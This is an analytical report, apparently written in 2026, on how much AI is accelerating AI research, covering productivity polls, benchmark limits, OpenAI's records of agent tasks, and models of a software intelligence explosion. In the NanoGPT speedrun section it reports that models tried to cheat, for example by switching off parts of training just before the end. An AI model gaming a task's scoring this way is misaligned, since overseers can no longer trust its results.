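Since then, evidence on individual productivity has come mostly from self-reports. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, staff estimated about half that for Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. The median answer in Anthropic's March poll was 4x.

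METR called the Slack polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because one person's gain is not the same as the company's. In May 2026, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey on similar grounds, saying that the sample was small, the questions were coarse and the framing could have affected the answers. METR also cited its own research on how badly people judge their speed.

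### Lines of code and faster training code

Anthropic's other internal figures count output, so they don't depend on anyone's impressions. The best known is the eightfold rise in code per engineer. Anthropic says it does not reward people for writing more lines, which removes one reason to pad the total. But code now takes so little effort to produce that engineers can write things they would once have skipped.

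Claude's success rate on the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks is a better sign, because somebody has to judge whether the work was right. Tom's Hardware reports that it reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The article also notes that these figures are self-reported and unaudited, and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

Claude's 52x speedup of training code shows that it can now carry out a long series of optimisations on its own when it gets an immediate and exact score for each attempt. It doesn't mean that Anthropic trains its models 52 times as fast. The code in the test trains a small AI and starts with so much room for improvement that a person can speed it up fourfold in a working day. Engineers have already spent years tuning the code that trains the company's large models.

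### Why a 12x worker does not mean a 12x company

Anthropic's polls could overstate the pace of progress even if every employee answered honestly. Suppose a researcher spends half the day using AI on essential work, which goes twice as fast as by hand, and the other half having AI make charts and tools that would take twenty times as long without it. All of this would take eleven days by hand, so an honest answer to "how much faster are you?" might be 11x. But without AI, the researcher would have skipped most of the charts and spent one full day on the essential work. The real gain is about 2x, plus whatever the charts were worth.

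Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a stricter test. If the uplift is 4x, the company should be indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but employees who do all their work, including thinking, writing and meetings, four times as fast. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI met this test, and said it would radically shorten its timelines if it came to believe otherwise.

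Even if the reported uplift is accurate, the company's pace of progress would rise by less. In the earlier example, where half of all progress came from chips and algorithms improved with the square root of labour, an uplift of 12x would give a pace of about 2.2x, and an uplift of 6x about 1.7x. When staff estimates doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest model, the implied pace therefore rose by about 30%. For the same reason, if employees reported twice their true uplift, the implied pace would be overstated by much less than a factor of two.

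Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the opposite direction, from METR's finding that the pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, to how much faster researchers must be. Algorithms would have to improve about two to three times as fast, which by the same square-root rule takes four to nine times as much labour. The labour required also grows over time, because a company that makes discoveries faster uses up the easy ones sooner. Cotra estimates that after several months at the higher pace, the uplift has to be around 10x, which is surprisingly close to the 12x that staff reported.

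The match supports METR's conclusion, but less strongly than it seems. METR had seen the staff surveys before it estimated AI's share, so the two numbers are not independent. The 10x also depends on the square-root assumption. If algorithmic progress rose only with the cube root of labour, improving algorithms two to three times as fast would take 8 to 27 times the labour, even before counting the ideas that researchers had used up. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain. Few people had expected such a speedup. The AI-safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

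All these calculations treat a point on the capability index as a fixed amount of progress. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and accepts that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it favours work that is easy to check. Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that OpenAI's records of its own research tasks show much slower gains than benchmark trends predict.

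## Do benchmark trends describe real research work?

Naam objects to inferring dates from benchmark scores. METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's capability index are based mostly on tasks whose answers are quick to check. Forecast milestones such as the Superhuman AI Researcher also depend on work that is vague and hard to judge, like deciding what to try next or noticing that a good result is a fluke. If AI improves at both kinds of work at the same rate, benchmarks still show how fast a milestone is approaching, even though scores overstate usefulness. If it improves faster at checkable tasks, forecasts based on benchmarks will be too early, and the error will grow the further ahead the forecast date is.

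Until September 2026, almost nobody outside the AI companies could test whether benchmark trends describe real research work. Since then, OpenAI and Google have published figures on how often AI agents succeed at the tasks their researchers give them. Several groups have also had AI do research and judged the results.

### What benchmark tasks leave out

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* builds on METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. A program scores every answer, which leaves little room for tasks that need judgement. The AI never has to cooperate or compete with other agents, it rarely has to make a limited resource last, and its mistakes seldom have consequences for it. Witkin concludes that the benchmark is almost worthless as evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. That conclusion is too strong, because an AI that fails at well-specified programming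 tasks of a given length is unlikely to succeed at vague ones of the same length. A time horizon is therefore at least a rough upper limit for similar work.

The gap between benchmarks and real work probably widens as tasks get longer. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that real tasks often depend on other people, that the goals of a task change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good. These problems matter more in a month-long project than in a half-hour one. Extending the benchmark to month-long tasks is also expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many programmers would also have to leave their jobs to take part.

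Time horizons also differ between subjects. In a note on their limitations, METR (2026) reported that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models see poorly. For making coffee in a real kitchen, the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about two minutes. METR also noted that in SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's test built from paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed, even though price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes. A task's length may therefore be a good guide to its difficulty only within a set of tasks like METR's.

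### OpenAI's records of its own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covered tasks that its researchers had given to coding agents between January and July. OpenAI used an AI classifier to determine whether each task had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. Success rates generally rose for tasks of several lengths. But a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

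OpenAI announced in the same report that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition allows for a lot of help and covers only well-defined tasks, so a system could meet it and still be poor at the vaguer parts of research.

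The success rates excluded every task whose outcome the classifier could not determine. Most of these were probably vaguer tasks, so even these records of real work overrepresent work that is easy to check.

The November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), has a longer series and more detail, and measured how often agents finished tasks without help. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. The type of work affected success at least as much as the length. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives the rates for three broad categories, and the Russian technology site iXBT adds two narrower ones in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

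| Type of work | Share that agents completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

The bottom row, inference and serving code, is surprising because benchmarks suggest that AI is best at writing code. This code runs finished models for users, and it has to work with large existing systems that a benchmark task would leave out. The 29% of environment-building tasks that agents could do alone in October matters more for forecasts of a runaway. Environments are the exercises in which models learn by trial and reward, and Cindy Wu objected to Patel that building them is most of the work of making AI.

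Researchers nevertheless find the agents extremely useful. OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports a smaller poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model. An agent that fails half the time can still be very useful if a researcher can quickly see that it has failed and ask again.

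Most ideas still come from people. According to Infobae, researchers who worked on the pre-training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them said they had worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his own main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. These are recollections from a handful of people, but they suggest that Codex has begun to contribute ideas to pre-training research.

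### How Naam gets from hours to minutes

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compares these records with the horizons that benchmark trends imply. He starts from a rule of thumb linking the two main measures of progress. Among the models METR has tested, an extra five points on Epoch AI's index went with a doubling of the 80% time horizon, so forecasters can use the index to estimate the horizon of a model METR has not measured. Todd applied this rule to Anthropic's version of the index and estimated that the strongest models could complete tasks 30 to 40 hours long.

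Naam then estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks lasting 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google, which published a chart like OpenAI's when it released Gemini Argon. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's data imply because he allowed for faulty tools and for researchers giving agents ambiguous or impossible tasks. The benchmark-based estimates are about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as his figures. He calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100.

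Part of that difference comes from whose working time is used. METR's task lengths are the times of skilled people who are new to the project, while OpenAI's are estimates for real research tasks. Naam concedes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster than METR's workers. If OpenAI's estimates reflect such experts, a task that its researchers would finish in 16 minutes could take a METR worker 160 minutes, which would shrink the gap to about 3.3x. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project had also expected benchmark and real-world times to differ.

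A fixed gap delays a forecast less than its size suggests, because exponential growth closes it in a few doublings. Naam accepts this and notes that even a hundredfold gap takes only about seven doublings to close. The delays below assume that the horizon doubles every four months.

| Gap between benchmark and real work | Doublings | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 100x (the original *AI 2027* scenario, at least) | 6.6 | 27 months |
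| 41x (Google) | 5.4 | 21 months |
| 33x (OpenAI) | 5.0 | 20 months |
| 3.3x (OpenAI, if its experts are ten times faster) | 1.7 | 7 months |

A growing gap between benchmark and real-world horizons matters far more than a constant one. Kokotajlo once wondered whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough for an Automated Coder. Going from 16 minutes to a month of working time, about 167 hours, takes a little over nine doublings. That is 37 months if real-world horizons double every four months, and 74 if they double every eight. Naam's most serious claim is therefore that the gap is growing. His evidence is that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied.

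A rough check is possible with the four percentages that OpenAI published for March and October. Drawing the same kind of S-shaped curve that METR uses through the two points for each month gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the benchmark trend, while the 80% horizon barely moved. Doubling a task's length halved the agent's odds of success in March but cut them by a little over a third in October. Agents became much better at long tasks but kept failing at many short ones, presumably because of problems that have little to do with length, such as an unclear request or missing background knowledge. That would also fit the results for the freelance jobs, where price did not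 predict success.

This calculation is fragile. The 80% figures are far below two hours, the length of the shortest tasks in the data, and lowering one October percentage by one point would raise the 16 minutes to 20. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because he adjusted OpenAI's data and this calculation uses them unadjusted. Still, the calculation suggests that Naam and the forecasters he criticises could both be right, if progress has been fast at the 50% level and slow at the 80% level.

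Changes in the mix of tasks make both trends harder to interpret. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may reflect changes in what researchers choose to delegate. The rise from 23% to 46% overstates progress if researchers have learned which requests agents handle well, but understates it if growing trust has led them to hand over messier work. In the second case, Naam's 80% horizon would also understate progress. Google has published data for only one period, which isn't enough to settle the question. OpenAI could settle it by testing each new model on the same set of old research tasks.

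### Six days to do a research project

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues directly tested how AI agents handle the open-ended part of research, using a method they call "shadow evaluation". They asked the researchers behind two AI papers that had not yet been published to write down their main research questions. AI agents then had six days and thousands of dollars of computing and model use to answer the same questions and write a paper. The original researchers, who had already spent months on the problem, reviewed the results. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have learned the answers in training or found them online.

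The expert reviewers rejected both papers outright. They were impressed by some of the directions the agents proposed, but the agents soon dropped these after trying them on poor or artificial data. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. They finished hours early with more than half of their model budget unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the experts later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings.

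These failures reflect poor project management more than a lack of technical skill, which is why they matter for forecasts of automated research. A human researcher who learned on the second day that the data were bad would look for better data. However, the test covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have favoured their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for doubting explosive progress, and they recruited co-authors who disagree with them. Some of those co-authors thought the agents lacked creativity, while others thought the agents had stuck to an early idea and could not make use of criticism. Better software around the model might fix the second problem without a more capable model.

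AI looks more capable on TasteVal, the test of research taste that NDTV credits with helping to change Clark's forecast. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts on it with less computing. The difference probably comes from what the AI had to decide. The models in TasteVal did not have to choose which problems were worth studying, while the agents in the shadow evaluations had to work out what would count as a convincing answer and recognise when their approach would not produce one. An AI could be excellent at choosing the next experiment and still spend six days on a project that a good researcher would have abandoned.

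METR found a similar weakness in its benchmark report of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that needs judgement. They did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, which is part of its staff's job, the staff considered none of the designs useful.

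The best designs from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were graded "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A count of useful designs would have stayed at zero throughout that year and shown no progress. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, so forecasters may have to rely on a few grades like these for the skills they most need to predict.

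### What a 1% improvement costs

Another METR measure, the "expenditure horizon", compares costs instead of grading work as pass or fail. It is the budget at which an AI and a person would achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper only below that budget. METR counts the cost of running the AI, the chips used in experiments and the human hours.

METR measured research effort on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 steps since May 2024. METR interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of that time went into ideas that failed.

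The AI models started from a version that volunteers had already heavily optimised, and each run could spend up to $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 achieved a speedup of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, compared with about $250,000 of human effort on the whole project. The contest's maintainer judged that about 70% of the AI ideas could be added to the project, but considered most of them minor adjustments to settings. The models also tried several times to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the end.

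After two years of competition, the volunteers had already found the obvious gains in NanoGPT, so it is a better guide to work on large models than the easily improved code that Claude sped up 52-fold at Anthropic. Still, METR tested no model newer than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and those two were considerably better than earlier models. METR also measured AI working alone, which is not how most researchers use it. A person who gives the AI only suitable tasks should do better than either would alone, although METR has previously found that this doesn't always happen.

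### Mathematics as the test case

Mathematics is the extreme case of a field whose answers a machine can check, and AI's results in it changed abruptly in the autumn of 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. The proof first ran to 17.4 million lines, and Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, made it possible to verify. Anthropic later used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines.

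Benchmark trends gave little warning of this. In January, METR had described horizons in mathematics as fairly similar to those in software, where the best models could manage tasks that take people a few hours. A forecaster who took that horizon literally would not have expected a proof that generations of experts had failed to find. So benchmarks can understate what AI will do in some kinds of research and overstate it in others.

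Automatic checking explains much of this, because it lets a system succeed even if almost all its attempts fail. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of finding a correct proof on each independent attempt. After 300 attempts, it has about a 95% chance of having found at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), and a proof checker can pick it out without anyone reading the failed ones. If a person had to spend a day judging each attempt, the same AI would be of little use. In work like mathematics, Naam's 80% horizon is therefore a poor measure of what AI can achieve, because low reliability mainly means using more computing power. In work where mistakes are hard to spot, it may be a better guide than the 50% horizon.

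This also shows how steady progress can produce a sudden jump. A model's chance of solving a hard problem can rise from one in a million to one in a thousand without anyone seeing a success, unless they run thousands of attempts. Another tenfold improvement, or ten times as many attempts, can then produce solutions to many problems of similar difficulty within weeks. So when critics point out that AI has produced no useful evaluation design or no accepted paper, their evidence can't rule out a jump next year.

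However, mathematics is a poor model for other research in one important way. The Riemann hypothesis is stated precisely, and a proof would settle it. AI research often starts without a precise question, which is where the agents in the shadow evaluations went wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI can quickly improve anything with a clear score, such as the speed and efficiency of existing models, but they doubt that this would lead to general explosive progress.

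A clear score isn't always enough for AI models to make large gains. On the NanoGPT speedrun, which is scored by training time, the models METR tested gained 1.5% at best. A lucky run could look like a real improvement, whereas a proof checker gives the same result every time, so the models could not simply try thousands of ideas and keep whatever passed.

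## Do new ideas get harder to find faster than AI adds researchers?

An AI that could do every part of AI research, including the open-ended parts that agents handled badly in the shadow evaluations, would not necessarily lead to runaway progress. Better software lets the same chips run more automated researchers, but for progress to run away, their number has to grow faster than new ideas get harder to find.

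The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from a study of a range of industries by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. For computer chips, they found that keeping Moore's law going takes 18 times as much research as it did in 1971, according to EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*.

Over about four decades, research effort on chips rose by a factor of 18, or just over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly 20 times. Each doubling of effort came with nearly five doublings of the transistor count. Chip progress never became a runaway because people did the research, and better chips didn't add chip designers. If AI did all of AI research, however, better software would add researchers.

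### The condition for a runaway

Most models of a software-only explosion use the same equation, which comes from the economics of growth. Let *S* stand for software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a fixed set of chips can do, and *R* for research effort:

growth rate of *S* = δ × *R*^λ × *S*^(−β)

Here δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once. It is usually below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's efforts. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

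If the number of researchers stays constant, growth slows as *S* rises. But if the researchers are themselves software running on fixed hardware, *R* rises in proportion to *S*, because doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers the hardware can run. The growth rate is then proportional to *S*^(λ − β), so progress speeds up when λ is larger than β. Forecasters usually write this condition as *r* > 1, where *r* = λ/β is the returns to research. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

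If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, *r* is 1.2. When software efficiency doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 1.52 (2^0.6), and the harder search for ideas multiplies it by 0.71 (2^−0.5). Growth is then 7% faster, so the next doubling takes about 93% as long as the last. If λ is only 0.35 and β is still 0.5, *r* is 0.7. The larger workforce then multiplies growth by only 1.27, too little to offset the harder search, and the next doubling takes about 111% as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month.

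| Returns to research | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Length of the eleventh |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 1.2 (λ = 0.6, β = 0.5) | 93% | 7.5 months | 15 days |
| *r* = 1 (λ = 0.5, β = 0.5) | 100% | 10 months | 1 month |
| *r* = 0.7 (λ = 0.35, β = 0.5) | 111% | 17 months | 2.8 months |

If *r* is just above 1, progress accelerates only gently. With the numbers in the first row, software has to become ten billion times more efficient before progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

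Progress can also be very fast for a while when *r* is below 1, because automating research would speed it up before the feedback had any effect. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden consider a company that replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They estimate that software progress would initially be about eight times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a range of 2x to 32x. Part of their evidence is a survey of only five AI researchers, whose answers for overall progress ran from 2x to 20x.

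Suppose software efficiency is doubling every three months, the pace then jumps eightfold, and *r* is 0.7. The pace would return to its old level only after 20 doublings, which is a million-fold improvement. Those doublings would take about two years, instead of five at the old pace. People who think *r* is below 1 have good reason to doubt a runaway, but they should still expect a few turbulent years if AI takes over the research.

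### Estimates of the returns to research

Forecasters estimate *r* from past data by counting how many times software efficiency doubled for each doubling of the research behind it. Epoch AI did this for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, and got about 1.4. In a later Epoch AI analysis, Ho and Whitfill got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. Two of their three 90% intervals include values below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

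In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Jack Clark, calculated what these central estimates imply after full automation. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster after about a year and a half, so a year of progress at today's pace would take five weeks.

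That speed depends heavily on λ. Naam points out in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that with a λ of 1.40, doubling the research workforce makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. Most economists assume that λ is at most 1, because extra researchers get in each other's way. With the same *r* of about 1.4 but a λ of 0.6, the tenfold speedup would take about three years instead of a year and a half. So even if we knew *r* precisely, we would know only whether progress accelerates, not how quickly.

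Davidson and Houlden start from the computer vision figure and adjust it for ways in which an explosion would differ from the past.

| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficiency gains make AIs more capable as well as more numerous | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better tools, also count | 4 |
| Chips for experiments stop increasing | 3 |
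| Researchers can't look for methods that work only on ever larger sets of chips | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 as software moves closer to its limits | 1.2 |

Their final range is 0.4 to 3.6, and they put the chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump at about 60%. The adjustments are much larger than the distance between the final estimate and 1. The second row, for example, uses a factor of 2, a compromise between about 1.7 from small machine learning experiments and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Without that row, the calculation would give an *r* of about 0.6.

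Forethought then ran simulations that combined the initial jump, the returns to research and the distance to software's limits. They gave roughly a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. Three years of progress took the field from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. The simulations assume a fixed number of chips, which is a conservative assumption.

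The newest estimate, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), drops the assumption that more AIs can always make up for less capable ones. That assumption implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper instead separates improvements in efficiency, which is how much research AI does per chip on tasks it can already do, from improvements in capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

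An explosion requires both AI's efficiency and its capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, an AI company has plenty of AI labour for some tasks but has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of task, but the same chips have to cover all of them. Each improvement has its own returns, and the lower of the two determines whether progress accelerates. AI never takes over every task in this model, but the share left to people has to shrink quickly enough for an explosion.

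Tadepalli estimates the returns for capability at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and the returns for efficiency at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, and an explosion occurs in 49%. The capability estimate relies on METR's time horizons, which may improve faster than AI's performance on real research. But the model makes capability returns proportional to the growth of the horizon, so if real horizons grew only half as fast, the central estimate would be about 1.7, still above 1. Naam's objection to benchmarks therefore weakens this argument less than it weakens forecasts that read a date directly from the horizon trend.

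Luis Garicano and Alex Imas used a different economic model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* All the estimates above already include this effect, and most are still near or slightly above 1.

### Why the data are weak

Estimates of *r* cluster around 1, the value that separates runaway progress from a slowdown, so small errors can change the conclusion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates *r* by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. It assumes that both triple every year, which gives exactly 1. But the published estimates it lists for algorithmic efficiency range from 1.5x a year, for the early training stage of small models, to 10x a year, for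 all kinds of software improvement. With the same growth in research effort, *r* would be about 0.4 at the low end and 2.1 at the high end.

Tadepalli finds that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, while learning everything else would remove 24%. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

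Research effort is also hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill counted the different authors who published papers in each subfield. That count leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped, and it captures little of the secret work inside companies. Company headcounts include many people who don't do research. AI agents now do part of the work, and outsiders have no figures for how much companies spend on them. OpenAI said the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than anyone has measured, *r* is lower than estimated.

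A more basic problem is that software and hardware improved at the same time, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from the growing supply of chips, and would stop if that supply stopped growing. One sign of this is that OpenAI and Epoch AI measured efficiency on the same image-recognition benchmark and got different rates. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every nine months. OpenAI held performance fixed, which removes most of the effect of growing scale, and found that it doubled every 16 months.

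These estimates can also be too low. Most leave out improvements made after the main training run, which have driven much of the recent progress. They also measure the cost of training an AI of a given ability, but the number of automated researchers depends on the cost of running it. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of running a model of a given ability fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, partly because of cheaper hardware. If most of that drop came from software, the automated workforce could grow much faster than training efficiency suggests.

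Experiments could reduce the uncertainty, and Ho and Whitfill think they are the best way forward. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing power, and compare their progress. AI agents could stand in for some of the extra staff to save money. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the people, twice the chips or both. But even a good experiment at today's scale would not show what happens when a workforce grows a thousandfold. Predicting that would mean relying on equations that economists have tested mainly on technologies that improve by a few per cent a year.

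### How strong the feedback is today

Most estimates of *r* are for a company where AI already does all the research. While people still do some of it, doubling software efficiency doesn't double research effort, so the feedback is weaker. Naam calculated in September 2026 that the current feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

Naam's most striking input comes from OpenAI, where tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) used per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. Each doubling of AI use therefore came with about 7% more experiments. If experiments were a good measure of research effort and *r* were between 1 and 2, the loop would have between a tenth and a fifth of the strength it needs, in line with his estimate. Naam also cites the steep diminishing returns to longer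 training and longer thinking time, and Anthropic's report that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining its current pace.

Cunningham and colleagues did a similar calculation with Anthropic's figures and found a smaller gap. Past data suggest that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to Epoch AI's capability index. With an *r* of 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, and staff reported an uplift of 4x, or about 9% per point. On these figures, the loop would need to be stronger to sustain itself, but by a factor of less than two.

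But a 4x uplift for staff raises research effort by less than 4x, because chips are also an input. By one estimate, about a third of the cost of developing frontier models went on researchers' salaries. If people's work counts for a third of research effort, 9% becomes 3%, and the loop would have to be about five times stronger. So the two calculations are closer than they look, and Naam's range reasonably describes the recent past. Two of the economists called their own calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

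The best reply to Naam is that companies can pass through the stage his figure describes without a self-sustaining loop. As long as they keep adding chips and money, their models keep improving and AI takes over more of the research, even if the feedback couldn't continue without them. The loop's strength also changes along the way. Cunningham and colleagues think each point on the index already adds more to research than it used to, which fits the pattern Lifland and colleagues used in one of their forecasts. Counting experiments also leaves out any gain from choosing better ones.

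Recent speedups give a rough test of the loop's strength. A loop too weak to sustain itself still amplifies growth from other sources. If it has a fraction *G* of the strength it needs to sustain itself, the equation implies that software eventually improves 1/(1 − *G*) times as fast as it would without feedback. With Naam's range of a tenth to a fifth, that is 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast. OpenAI's reported speedup of about 1.2x fits that range well. Anthropic's near doubling is too large to fit if METR is right that AI caused most of it, because a doubling needs a loop with at least half the required strength. However, Anthropic may have had a one-time gain when its staff first got agents good enough to rely on. Such a gain would fade, and it wouldn't show that the loop was strong.

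### More agents or better ones

Naam also doubts that full automation would add as much research effort as the equation assumes. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, but this doesn't show how much the last few thousand agents contributed. From experiments with teams of agents, Naam concludes that larger teams get through many problems faster but gain very little on harder ones. Each doubling of the team's size adds the same small amount, or less. If output rose with the number of agents to the power of 0.2, for example, doubling output would take 32 times as many agents. In the growth equation, with a β of 0.5, a λ of 0.2 gives an *r* of only 0.4.

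These results are a serious objection to forecasts that treat a million copies of today's models as a million good researchers. They are weaker evidence about a whole research programme, where agents could work on thousands of separate problems without duplicating each other. Naam accepts that the experiments are few and imperfect, and expects to revise his view as better data appear.

Faster agents also avoid much of the duplication that limits larger teams. In Forethought's model, having 30 times as many researchers makes software progress 2.8 times as fast, while having the same number think 30 times as fast makes it 5.5 times as fast. Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, says today's AIs already work about ten times as fast as people. Since they also work nights and weekends, he expects each one to do about 50 times as much in a week as a human researcher. However, fast researchers still have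 to wait for experiments to finish.

Agents could also become more capable, which Naam considers the most important improvement. He expects a self-sustaining loop to need repeated conceptual breakthroughs and doubts that copies of today's models can make them. His argument would be much weaker if a new generation of models made such breakthroughs on their own.

### Where an explosion would stop

Software can only get so much out of a given amount of computing, and no program could make a pocket calculator think like an expert. Whatever *r* is at the start, it has to fall below 1 as software approaches this limit, and the explosion then slows down. Nobody knows how far away the limit is. Davidson and Houlden estimate that when AI first automates AI research, software will still be able to make training between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient (6 to 16 factors of ten).

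They get this range by comparing AI training with human learning. By one estimate, the brain does about 10²⁴ calculations over a lifetime of learning. If training the first fully automated researcher takes 10²⁸, AI could become about 10,000 times more efficient before matching human learning. Allowing for uncertainty, they put this gap at a factor of 100 to 1 million.

The second step is to estimate how far human learning falls short of the best possible. People live too briefly to see much data, since 30 years at one data point per second is only about a billion data points. They spend much of their time on things unrelated to their profession, and few have excellent teachers. Brains also face physical constraints, such as slow signals, that computers don't. Multiplying the estimates for all these limits gives a gap of 4 to 14 factors of ten. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to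 10 because some of the gains probably overlap.

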